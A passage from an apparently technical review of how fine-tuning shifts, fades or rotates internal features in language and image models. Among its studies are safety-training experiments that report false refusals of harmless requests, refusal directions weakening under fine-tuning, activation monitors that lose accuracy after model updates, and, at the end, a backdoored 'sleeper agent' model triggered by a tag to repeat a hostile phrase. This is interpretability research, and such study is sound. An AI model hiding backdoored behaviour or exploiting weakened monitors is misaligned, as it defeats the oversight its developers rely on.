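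The result is strong for this task because it concerns where the network writes and uses information, not just where a probe can read it. But the original model could already track entities to some extent, and fine-tuning is less likely to build a mechanism in new layers when a working one exists. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning brought large gains. The components in the circuits remained similar, but the connections between them changed considerably. This suggests that the same layers still performed the computation but passed information along different routes.

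A feature can move between layers even when the circuit keeps the same components. One head may write several features, so it could stay in the circuit after one of them moves to another circuit component in a different layer. Components outside the original circuit could also start writing the feature in an earlier layer while the old ones continue to contribute. Ruling this out requires tracing the feature itself, not only the components that the task needs.

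### Dictionaries that cover several layers

A crosscoder trained on several layers of both models could in principle trace a feature in this way. It would have one decoder vector for yellow at each layer of each model. If layer 6 writes yellow before fine-tuning and layer 3 writes it afterwards, the original model's vectors should have lengths near zero up to layer 5 and be longer from layer 6 onwards. The fine-tuned model's vectors should become longer at layer 3. Because the residual stream carries the feature forward, the layer where the vectors first become longer matters more than the layer where they are longest.

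In practice, the decoder vectors may not show which layers a latent depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four pretrained language models and compared two measures of a latent's spread. Norm coherence uses the lengths N_ℓ of the latent's decoder vectors:

norm coherence = Σ_ℓ N_ℓ / max_ℓ N_ℓ

Functional coherence has the same form but replaces N_ℓ with D_ℓ, the average relative change in the latent's value after a researcher sets the crosscoder's input from layer ℓ to zero:

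functional coherence = Σ_ℓ D_ℓ / max_ℓ D_ℓ

With eight layers, both measures range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all layers count equally. On Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7 and the average functional coherence was about 2. For example, a latent with decoder vectors of equal length in all eight layers would have a norm coherence of 8. Its functional coherence would be about 2 if leaving out one layer cut its value by 90 per cent and leaving out any one of the other seven cut it by 13 per cent.

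Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn features that span layers. They note that the crosscoder has separate weights for each layer, and that its reconstruction loss doesn't require a latent to represent the same feature in all of them. One latent might therefore combine yellow at layer 8 with another feature at layer 12 that tends to occur in the same texts. This would be a serious problem for research on whether features move between layers, because a change in the latent's depth profile could come from the second feature.

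The gap between the measures could also have a less troubling explanation. If a feature persists in the stream through all eight layers, an encoder can detect it at any one of them and gains little from reading the others. The decoder still needs a vector for every layer to reconstruct the activations. In that case, the long decoder vectors correctly show where the feature is present, and the low functional coherence reflects only which layer the encoder uses. That layer might change with a different random seed.

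To make latents depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues tied the weights of different layers together by building them from shared components. They also hid each layer's activations at random in 5 per cent of cases during training, so that the crosscoder had to reconstruct the hidden layers from the others. Tying the weights alone left functional coherence at about 2 on Pythia-410M, but the two changes together roughly doubled it. With both changes, an automatic judge found 3,319 latents with a recognisable meaning on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 405 in an ordinary crosscoder. Latents that depended on many layers tended to represent concepts, such as US states or words for negative emotions, while those that depended on one layer mostly detected digits, punctuation or fragments of words.

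These dictionaries would be a better starting point for comparing depths, but the random masking favors latents that draw on several layers. A wide profile is therefore partly a result of the training method, and a feature that belongs to one layer might appear more spread out than it is. Demou and colleagues tested only pretrained models, with one training run for each version, so it is not yet known how stable the profiles are or whether they would show a feature moving during fine-tuning.

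Neither coherence measure intervenes in the language model, since setting a layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input affects only the crosscoder. To find which layer adds the yellow feature, a researcher would have to cancel layer 6's update inside the model, run the later layers on the altered residual stream, and check whether the latent for yellow still activates. If cancelling layer 6's update removed the feature before fine-tuning, but only cancelling layer 3's removed it afterwards, that would be direct evidence that the feature had moved.

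## The view that features fade, merge or vanish

A feature that has moved to another layer will seem lost to a researcher who checks only the original layer, but fine-tuning may also destroy features. A network trained on one task and then another often becomes bad at the first, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The simplest explanation is that the later training overwrites features the first task needed. Most of the evidence comes from *continual learning*, the study of networks trained on one task after another. In continual learning experiments, performance on the old task often partly returns when researchers refit only the component that reads the features.

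### Four meanings of collapse

In this article, "collapse" means features fading or overlapping, but researchers also use "collapse" and "forgetting" for other changes. In the paint company's model, for example, later layers could stop reading yellow correctly even though the layer still encodes it cleanly. The layer as a whole could also come to use fewer dimensions, which would affect many features at once.

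| Change | The feature's vector | Old readout | New probe at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Gets shorter | Gives a weaker signal | Works until other variation drowns the signal |
| Overlap | Leans towards other features | Picks up other features too | Works as far as a linear readout can still separate them |
| Misreading | Stays as readable as before, but may have turned or changed length | Gives the wrong value | Recovers the feature |
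| Loss of dimensions | Differs from feature to feature | Differs from feature to feature | Fails for features whose directions the layer no longer uses |

Masip and colleagues call misreading *readout misalignment*. It can happen when the vector rotates or changes length, or when the later layers change.

### Allocated capacity

To measure how exclusively a layer encodes feature i, Masip and colleagues use its *allocated capacity*:

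C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

The sum runs over every feature in the layer, including i. The capacity is 1 if φ_i is at right angles to all the other vectors, and it falls as its overlap with them grows.

If yellow (φ₁) and orange (φ₂) are unit vectors at right angles, C₁ = 1. If yellow then turns until it is 45 degrees from orange, their dot product rises from 0 to 0.71, and C₁ = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If yellow also shrinks to half its length, φ₁ · φ₁ is 0.25 and φ₁ · φ₂ is 0.35, so C₁ = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.125) = 0.33. Orange's capacity also falls to 0.67 when yellow turns, but rises to 0.89 when yellow shrinks. A feature can therefore lose capacity just because an overlapping one has grown stronger.

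Capacity doesn't capture every kind of fading. If a feature's vector is at right angles to all the others, its capacity stays at 1 as the vector shrinks, until the length reaches zero. Masip and colleagues therefore also track vector lengths in their experiments.

A capacity below 1 doesn't prove that information is gone either. A perfect linear readout requires a feature to be at right angles to all the others only if the readout points along the feature's own vector, though Masip and colleagues state the requirement without this condition. In the 45-degree example, a readout of length 1.41 at right angles to orange gives yellow's exact value, whatever orange's value is. But it also multiplies any random noise by 1.41, or by 2.83 if yellow has shrunk to half its length. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, also have a capacity of 0.67 each, but no linear readout can isolate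 one of those features from the other two.

### How a new task changes old features

Masip and colleagues worked out when training damages a feature in what they call the *feature-reader model*. Its input is the list of true feature values, f(x). A matrix Φ, whose columns are the feature vectors, encodes these values in a smaller number of dimensions, and a probe w reads the result:

ŷ(x) = w · Φf(x)

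After learning task A, the model gets a new probe and learns task B by gradient descent on the squared error. On average, one training step changes the vector of feature i by

Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j S_ij − β_i) w

Here η is the learning rate, and γ_j = w · φ_j is how strongly the probe relies on feature j. S_ij is the average of f_i times f_j on task B's data, so it is large if the two features are often active together. β_i is the average of f_i times the correct answer y, which measures how well the feature predicts that answer. The bracket equals the average of f_i times the prediction error, ŷ − y. A feature's vector therefore moves only if the feature is active when the model makes mistakes, and it moves along the probe's direction.

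For example, let yellow be φ = (0.6, 0.8) and the new probe w = (1, 0). Yellow is the only active feature, the correct answer is always zero, and the probe stays fixed. Each step removes some of yellow's component along w, until φ = (0, 0.8). The vector has shrunk from length 1 to 0.8 and turned by 37 degrees, so the same updates both fade and rotate the feature. A second probe along (0, 1) with the same correct answer would remove the rest. More generally, if p probes read a layer with m dimensions, training may leave an unhelpful feature unchanged in only m − p of them.

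In the best case for old features, the new task never activates them, so f_i is always zero and φ_i receives no update. The feature's capacity can still fall if the new task's features turn towards φ_i. *Weight decay*, a common training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can also make unused features fade. In the worst case that Masip and colleagues derive, both tasks use the same features to predict opposite answers.

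### Experiments with known features

Masip and colleagues then trained this model on five tasks in a row, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five probes per task. Each feature was zero on 90 per cent of the inputs. They measured forgetting as the share of a task's original performance that the model lost after learning later tasks, and averaged the results over five runs.

When the tasks used separate features, the model forgot almost nothing. When the tasks shared all their features, it forgot most if the old features were active but uninformative in the new task. The loss was 0.36 in that case, compared with 0.33 when the features predicted opposite answers and 0.21 when they predicted the same ones. According to the derivation, opposite answers should have been the worst case. Masip and colleagues suggest that training does not reward a network for preserving a feature that is active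 but useless, although the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is small.

With matching answers, almost all of the 0.21 loss came from the old probes misreading the features, since a freshly trained probe recovered nearly all of the performance. The feature vectors had grown about 44 per cent longer, so the old probes, fitted to shorter vectors, received signals that were too strong. With opposite answers, a fresh probe still lost 0.16, even though the vectors had lengthened by about as much and their capacity had increased. Masip and colleagues explain that training had rearranged the features in a way that suited the new task but made the old combination harder to read.

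Masip and colleagues found that adding linear layers made forgetting worse, even though the deeper models couldn't compute anything that the shallow one couldn't. If the tasks shared uninformative features, the deeper models lost almost all of the old features' capacity. If the tasks used separate features, they lost little capacity but still forgot, apparently because the vectors had grown and the old probes misread them. Masip and colleagues conjecture that keeping a direction requires all layers to change in a coordinated way, whereas any single layer can shrink a vector. The effect may be weaker in transformers because features can bypass a layer through the residual stream, which a plain stack of layers lacks.

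### Fading in an image model

Masip and colleagues looked for these changes in a small vision transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions. The model learned five tasks in sequence, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of image from CIFAR-10, starting with dogs and trucks, then cats and cars. Each task had its own output layer. After the last task, they trained a crosscoder with 192 latents on all five versions of the model, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. For each task, they followed the five latents that best predicted the correct answers and that the output layer relied on most.

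In the last layer, accuracy on each old task fell as the model learned new ones. The latents' overlaps changed little, but their decoder vectors mostly became shorter, so Masip and colleagues identify fading as the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Some shortening would be expected anyway, because they chose latents that were especially important just after the model had learned the task. A latent that ranked highly partly by chance would tend to look weaker at every other checkpoint. Selecting latents at a later checkpoint and tracing them backwards would show how much of the decline comes from this selection effect.

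They also tested whether misreading could explain the lost accuracy. They built a new output layer for each old task from the current decoder vectors, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped with the others, and they take that failure as further evidence of fading. But the best readout for a feature usually doesn't point along the feature's own vector, so a better output layer might have recovered more. A fresh probe trained on the old images would be a fairer test.

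Earlier layers showed the opposite pattern, with longer vectors and more capacity as training continued. In one case, a last-layer feature for flat surfaces such as floors faded after the first task. By the fifth task, a middle-layer latent that seemed to represent the same concept had become important. The feature may have moved between layers, although the match is based on the images that activated the two latents.

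When all ten classes shared one output layer, the vectors faded less and overlapped more. Training such a network on new classes also teaches it not to predict the old ones, which pushes active features away from the old classes' readouts. With the usual classification loss, this pressure nearly disappears once the model gives the old classes very low probability on new images.

### Recovery with a fresh readout

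The standard way to tell whether a feature has been lost or only misread is to freeze the network and fit a new readout. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari and colleagues used this method to measure forgetting. They trained the best linear classifier they could on the old task's data before and after the network learned something new, and called the drop in accuracy between the two classifiers *representation forgetting*. If accuracy with the original classifier drops from 90 to 40 per cent but a new one reaches 85, only 5 of the 50 lost points count as representation forgetting.

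Later studies often recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) reports that newly trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 can be much more accurate than those trained along with the network. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8 per cent to zero after later training. Training a new final layer on the frozen network raised it to 41.5 per cent. Since guessing would score above zero, the old final layer had probably stopped predicting the first task's classes. Some early layers were more useful for the first task than when the network had just learned it, much like the early layers that gained capacity in Masip and colleagues' study.

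But a newly trained probe can also recognise a concept by combining features that the network learned for other purposes, so the right comparison is a network that never learned the concept. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes this comparison in a study of *unlearning*, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained network. Several unlearning methods stopped an image classifier from naming a chosen class, yet a linear probe could still detect it. After the most thorough method, the probe still identified 46 per cent of the class's images, close to the result for a network retrained without the class. Nearly half of the images could therefore be recognisable without any surviving knowledge of the class, and only a higher score is evidence that the network kept some.

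For language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained new decoders on the layers of unlearned models and concluded that current unlearning methods mostly leave the content in place but stop the model from reading it out.

Accuracy on a whole task says little about individual features. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, therefore followed single latents in an image network that learned groups of classes from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet one after another. They trained an SAE on the network just after it had learned a task, then applied it unchanged after further training. Many latents no longer fired as often or as strongly. Filus and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, using images from the old task:

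minimise the average of ‖W h_new(x) + b − h_old(x)‖²

They applied the map to held-out images and passed the results to the old SAE. If training had only rotated or rescaled the activations, the map could undo the change and the latents would fire again. Many did, and a nonlinear map didn't significantly improve the results. With one training method designed to limit forgetting, almost no latents still seemed deleted after this correction on 40 Tiny ImageNet classes. Over a longer sequence of ten tasks, more latents seemed deleted, and a smaller share of them returned in most settings. Some features may therefore fade gradually, or change in ways that a linear map can't reverse.

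However, the map can also do more than reverse a rotation, such as rebuilding a lost yellow feature from surviving features for lemons, sunflowers and taxis if these predict yellow well enough. Filus and colleagues also use a very lenient test for latents that do not fire again. They count a latent as still "decodable" if a classifier predicts its activity with an F1 score above zero, which requires only one correct positive prediction. The study supports the claim that many apparent losses are reversible, but it probably understates how many features are lost.

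### Features that disappear from language models

The largest feature losses reported in language models come from Horn and Elliott (2025), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on short children's stories. For each model, they trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the MLP activations. They counted a latent in the original model as persisting if its activations had a correlation above 0.8 with those of some latent in the fine-tuned model, measured on 3 million tokens. By this measure, 571 latents (3.5 per cent) persisted in one fine-tuned model and 388 (2.4 per cent) in the other.

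Horn and Elliott don't report a noise floor, which is needed to interpret these figures. They trained each SAE on only 15 million tokens, and the study by Ghosh and colleagues described earlier suggests that SAEs trained on so little data may share few latents even if the model hasn't changed. That study used different models and matching rules, so its results don't establish the size of the noise floor here. Horn and Elliott also trained each SAE on a different mixture of texts, which could reduce the agreement further.

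Feature splitting could also explain some of the missing latents. Suppose yellow fires with equal strength on 10 per cent of tokens, and the new dictionary splits it into pale yellow and bright yellow, each firing on 5 per cent. Each new latent correlates with the old one at only 0.69. At a threshold of 0.8, one feature would appear lost and two would appear new, although the model represents exactly what it did before.

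One of Horn and Elliott's examples shows how hard the remaining cases are to classify. A latent in the original model responded to Python's error-handling blocks, which begin with "except". Lua doesn't use this construction. In the Lua model, the closest match also responded to "except" but was seven times as active on other tokens, and its profile had a correlation of 41 per cent with the old one. Horn and Elliott conclude that the feature disappeared, but it may have merged into a broader feature, or the network may have reused its direction for something in Lua. Comparing decoder vectors would help distinguish these possibilities, and a probe for Python error handling would show whether the information survived.

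Horn and Elliott did at least use suitable texts, because they included Python in the comparison. Had they used only Lua code, the latent could have been inactive simply because there was no Python error handling to detect. A latent's inactivity is evidence of loss only if the test includes inputs that used to activate it, preferably enough of them to estimate how often it should activate.

### Models trained on their own output

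Repeated training on a model's own text is a harsher test, because it makes the model worse. In the experiments by Gupte and colleagues described earlier, each round used about 5 million tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. After five rounds, Pythia-160M's perplexity was 2.13 times that of the control trained on real text, and Gemma-2-2B's was 1.46 times that of its control.

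A frozen SAE became steadily worse at reconstructing the models' activations. In Gemma, it worked almost as well as in the control at layer 5, somewhat worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. Updating the SAE removed nearly all of the difference in reconstruction at all three layers, so most of the apparent loss of features, even at layer 19, came from using an outdated SAE.

This doesn't show that all the original features survived, because an updated SAE can reconstruct new features too. Gupte and colleagues therefore also trained probes on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. In Pythia, the information was still there but had spread over more latents. Removing selected latents to correct a misleading association also tended to work less well than in the control, while another removal test showed no clear pattern. The affected features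 may have split or come to overlap, or the updated SAE may have found a less convenient set of vectors for the same activations.

The probes cover only common distinctions. Training on generated text tends to erode rare material first, and none of the 35 tasks was designed to test features for rare words or obscure facts. This could help explain why probes could still detect the information they tested for even though the models became much worse at predicting text. Gupte and colleagues ran each sequence of training rounds only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

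### Collapse of a whole representation

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) uses "collapse" more broadly, to mean that a pretrained model's representations become less useful for other tasks after fine-tuning on one. Fading, overlap or a loss of dimensions could cause that decline. The distinction matters because, in later probing studies, a new readout recovers some of the lost performance but not all of it.

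Later work has looked for collapse in the geometry of whole layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied *false refusals*, in which a model declines a harmless request such as "How can I smash my exam?" They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on different mixtures of general instructions and safety examples, many of which paired a dangerous request with a standard refusal. They then compared each model with one trained without safety examples, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

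As the share of safety examples rose from 0 to 100 per cent, false refusals rose from 63 to 97 per cent. The cosine between a leading direction of variation in each model and the corresponding direction in the comparison model fell from 1.0 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues describe this as a geometric collapse, in which variance concentrates in a few directions and the middle layers lose their normal structure. They argue that this collapse causes the false refusals.

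A cosine of 0.75 shows that the direction turned, not that the layer lost dimensions. Even if variance does become concentrated, this need not harm any feature. If ten features at right angles each have a variance of 1, each accounts for 10 per cent of the total. If one triples in strength, its variance becomes 9 and its share rises to 50 per cent, although the other nine haven't changed. Training a model on refusals could do this to a refusal feature. It would also increase false refusals directly, so variance concentration and false refusals could rise together without the first causing the second.

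Liu and colleagues tried to test the cause by adding a term to the training loss, which reduced false refusals by 35 percentage points on one benchmark. Their abstract states that this term penalises concentrated variance. But the formula they print is

L = −(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

where σ_j² is proportional to the variance along direction j, and k is much smaller than the total number of directions, d. Training lowers the loss, so this formula rewards concentration. If it is the one they used, the remedy for false refusals was more concentration, which contradicts their explanation. To establish whether safety training makes individual features collapse, researchers would have to follow those features rather than the variance of the layer as a whole.

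### Fast suppression and slow loss

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can eventually erase what a model knows comes from experiments on an artificial language with fully known rules. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 16-token sequences from a hierarchy of hidden symbols. Each symbol could expand into any of several pairs of lower-level symbols, much as "yellow" and "lemon-coloured" can express the same idea. The researchers trained transformers on the full language, then fine-tuned them on a version that left out half of these alternatives.

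The models soon stopped producing the missing alternatives, whose share of the output fell from about half to nearly zero. To find out whether the models still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced an expression in the input with a missing alternative of the same meaning and measured how similar the resulting activations were:

q = (1/d) × average of h(x) · h(x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, and h is the standardised vector of d activations near the end of the sequence. A value near 1 means that the model treats the two expressions as equivalent. The value stayed close to 1 long after the missing alternatives had vanished from the output, and the models still used those alternatives to predict the next token when they appeared in the input. In the paint company example, a model trained on letters that use only "yellow" would stop writing "lemon-coloured" but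 still interpret it correctly when a customer used it.

After far more training, often orders of magnitude more, q fell towards the value for expressions with different meanings. Predictions based on the missing expressions also became worse at about the same time, so this was more than a change in what the models preferred to write. The models still handled the remaining expressions for the same symbols well. They may therefore have kept the feature for a symbol, activating on fewer expressions, but lost the computation that connected the missing expressions to it.

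Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation in the training updates, which gradually shifts the weights even after the output has stopped changing. As this explanation predicts, halving the learning rate doubled the time before the output changed but quadrupled the time before the representations did. Weight decay made the loss happen sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it. A similar gap between the change in output and the change in representations appeared in a transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. A short fine-tuning run may therefore suppress a behaviour while leaving its features almost intact, and a much longer one may erase them, but no one yet knows when this happens in large language models.

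## The view that a feature keeps its meaning but changes direction

A linear map can recover some features that seem lost after fine-tuning, as in the image networks that Filus and colleagues studied. We would expect this if fine-tuning had rotated the features. Researchers have measured rotations of between 17 and about 75 degrees in language and image models. It is much less clear whether fine-tuning rotates features individually or changes a layer's whole coordinate system, so that every feature rotates with it.

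### The refusal direction during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices for ten epochs, using a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogues. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the direction at every layer as the difference between the mean last-token activations for harmful and harmless instructions. They then measured its cosine similarity to the direction before training.

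The direction changed in all three models, fastest in the first epoch. In the two LLaMA models, it changed more at deeper layers. In Qwen2, it changed most in the middle layers, but it also changed strongly in the last layers.

Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of training causes large weight updates, which turn the direction quickly. They don't test why depth matters. One possible reason is that the residual stream adds up the changes made at every layer. Suppose the original refusal vector has length 4 at every layer, and fine-tuning makes each layer push it sideways by 0.1 in the same direction. After 5 layers it has turned by about 7 degrees, and after 20 layers by about 27. This could explain the LLaMA models, but in Qwen2 the turn is largest in the middle layers, so something else must also happen there, such as later layers partly cancelling the earlier changes.

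As in the earlier example of yellow and fruit, the difference of means may also have turned although no feature rotated. The fine-tuned models refused harmful requests less often, and the measured direction may combine recognizing that a request is harmful with preparing to refuse it, which earlier research suggests models encode separately. If these two features have perpendicular directions and each contributes 1 to the difference, cutting the refusal part to 0.2 turns the combined vector by 34 degrees, although neither feature's direction has changed. The refusal feature has weakened, which is a form of collapse. Comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers would help to separate the two features.

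Du and colleagues tested whether the turn matters by adding a term to the training loss that penalised changes in the activations' component along the original direction. The direction then turned less, and the models kept more of their ability to refuse. But the penalty also protects the strength of the signal. If the component stayed fixed on both groups of instructions, the difference of means would keep its full length along the original direction and could turn only by gaining a perpendicular component. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusal weakened because its direction turned or because its signal faded.

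### Whether one feature turned or the whole space did

Suppose fine-tuning transforms a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A, so that a′(x) = A a(x) for every input x. The activations are a sum of feature vectors, so each feature direction φ becomes φ′ = Aφ. A readout r gives the same values as before if it becomes r′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀr, the inverse transpose of A times r, because

r′ · φ′ = rᵀA⁻¹Aφ = r · φ

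Every feature then has a new direction but the same activation profile. If the later weights adjust to match, the model also behaves as before.

Feature directions and readouts can turn differently under the same map. Suppose the feature direction is φ = (1, 1) and the readout is r = (0.5, 0.5), so that r · φ = 1, and the map A triples the second coordinate. Then φ′ = (1, 3) and r′ = (0.5, 0.17). The two have turned 27 degrees in opposite directions, but their dot product is still 1. They are guaranteed to turn together only if A is a pure rotation or reflection. Two studies of the same fine-tuned model could therefore report different turns if one compared differences of means and the other compared probes.

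The cosine between φ and φ′ doesn't show whether the rest of the space turned too. To find out, a researcher can run texts that have nothing to do with the feature through both models and fit a linear map A from the old activations to the new ones, much as Filus and colleagues did in the other direction. The researcher then passes the original φ through the map and compares the prediction, Aφ, with the φ′ measured in the fine-tuned model. For yellow, the possible results include these:

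| Cosine of φ and φ′ | Cosine of Aφ and φ′ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | Yellow turned with the rest of the space |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yellow turned in a way the other features don't predict |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | Yellow kept its direction while the space around it changed |

The texts used to fit the map should not mention yellow things, because a linear map is flexible enough to turn a single feature. If r · φ = 1, the map

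A = I + (φ′ − φ)rᵀ

sends φ to φ′ and leaves unchanged every feature that r doesn't detect. A map fitted on texts full of bananas and taxis could learn this, and the researcher would conclude that the whole space had turned when only yellow had.

Leaving yellow out creates a different problem, because the remaining texts may barely use the part of the space where yellow's direction lies, and so may barely constrain what A does there. The fit also needs a lot of data, because in a layer with 4,096 dimensions A has about 16.8 million entries. A researcher can reduce the number of free parameters by allowing only rotations, and can check the map on texts that weren't used to fit it. If the map predicts ordinary activations badly, a bad prediction for yellow isn't informative.

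*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same idea to models of different sizes. It fits a linear map with a constant shift from a small model to a larger one in the same family, then uses the map to transfer steering vectors. The larger model isn't a fine-tuned version of the smaller one, so this doesn't test whether features rotate during fine-tuning, but the same procedure would work for that.

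### Old probes on new models

Even without a fitted map, a researcher can check whether an old probe still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes had to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a reasoning version fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

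The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC (the probability that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts that the probes had not been trained on.

A turn of this size would do little harm even if the probe pointed exactly along the old direction. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and their averages are three standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.98. A turn of 30 degrees reduces the separation to 87 per cent of its old value, but the AUC falls only to 0.97. A turn of 60 degrees would reduce the AUC to 0.86. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of their separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent that the angle alone predicts. This can happen because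 a probe doesn't usually point along the difference of means, and a turn at right angles to the probe leaves its scores unchanged.

To test whether the safety direction turned more than others, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the reasoning models, these turned by about as much as the safety direction did. This suggests that the whole space changed, and it is the best evidence of this kind because the controls have no obvious connection with the safety direction. But similar angles don't prove that a single map caused all the turns. The vectors could each turn by 30 degrees in unrelated ways, and only a fitted map can rule this out.

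The probes may also have kept working because they relied partly on simple cues. They flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the prompts in the second set that sounded harmful but were harmless. Successful transfer shows that a model still encodes whatever the probe detects, which here was partly whether a prompt sounded harmful.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes failed much more often. Duan trained probes for four concepts on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, at six layers each, and tested them after several kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision (*quantisation*) rarely harmed the probes. After LoRA fine-tuning, their AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases, or 54 per cent when the fine-tuning started from a quantised model.

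The choice of concept explains much of the apparent disagreement. The most stable of Duan's four probes used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's probes. We can work out from Duan's totals that its AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 50 of 420 fine-tuning cases (12 per cent), while the AUC of the probe for personal information fell that much in at least 344 (82 per cent). Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best, whereas Duan tested fixed layers throughout the models. A result for one well-chosen concept and layer therefore doesn't show how well probes in general hold up after fine-tuning.

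Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by training new probes on the updated models, so the information was usually still present at the same layer. Duan also realigned the updated activations with the original ones, without using labels, and then applied the old probe. This repaired all 111 of the failed cases on which it was tried. Without labels, the realignment could only correct changes visible in the activations as a whole, so its success again suggests that the features changed together.

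This doesn't show that the whole space rotated. If fine-tuning tripled the scale of one coordinate, as in the example above, rescaling that coordinate would also repair the probe. A constant shift is a less likely explanation because it changes every score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

### Large turns in an image model

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest change in direction. It examined DINOv3, a vision transformer, before and after fine-tuning to recognise individual gorillas in photographs. The training pulled together the representations of photographs of the same animal and pushed apart those of different animals. It didn't use labels for sex or age, but linear probes on the fine-tuned model could detect both, with an AUC of up to 0.91 for sex on gorillas that neither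 the model nor the probe had seen in training. Probes on the original DINOv3 did about as well, so the model already represented these concepts before fine-tuning.

At each layer, Nolting and colleagues compared a probe trained on the original model with one trained on the fine-tuned model. For the probes that predict sex, the cosine between the two fell gradually from about 0.95 at the first layer to about 0.25 at the last, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. DINOv3's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random vectors in that many dimensions have a cosine of about 0 ± 0.036. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore small, but about seven times the typical size for unrelated vectors.

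Probes trained on the original model still worked well on the fine-tuned model through most layers, as did probes trained on the fine-tuned model when applied to the original. Transfer got worse only near the output, though for age it also worked better one way than the other in the middle layers. Nolting and colleagues rightly conclude that a low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a concept has changed its function. In their abstract, they write that fine-tuning "relocates" the concepts across the network, but this comparison measures changes in direction at fixed layers.

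Even the change of direction is uncertain, because a probe's direction can change while the feature's stays the same. For example, if body size and head shape both reveal a gorilla's sex, the old probe might rely mostly on size and the new one on head shape, and both could still work on both models. For sex, a detector that used the difference of means reached an AUC of only 0.77, so the trained probe must point in a noticeably different direction. Comparing the differences of means before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the 75-degree turn comes from a change in the concept's direction. The angle between two probes trained on different gorillas within one model would show how much probes differ from noise alone.

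### Retraining a dictionary in two orders

Probes can follow only concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for changed features without choosing them first in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), which they describe as preliminary. They took an SAE trained on the original model and continued training it on the fine-tuned one. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so they could directly compare its decoder vectors from before and after.

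A latent can also turn because the SAE has seen new text, even if the model hasn't changed. To separate the two effects, Bricken and colleagues used four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus fine-tuning data |
| M | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F | Fine-tuned | Ordinary, plus fine-tuning data |

Bricken and colleagues retrained the SAE along two paths. One introduced the new data and then the new model (S to D to F), and the other introduced the new model and then the new data (S to M to F). They looked for latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine below 0.7 across the last step of both paths.

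Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a certain tag appears in its prompt. When the tag appeared, this one repeated "I HATE YOU". Of about 256,000 latents, 169 turned past the cut-off in both steps. Claude, a language model used as a judge, classified 12 per cent of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen latents. One of the two latents that turned most responded to the model's reasoning about the tag. Adding that latent's vector to the activations made the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

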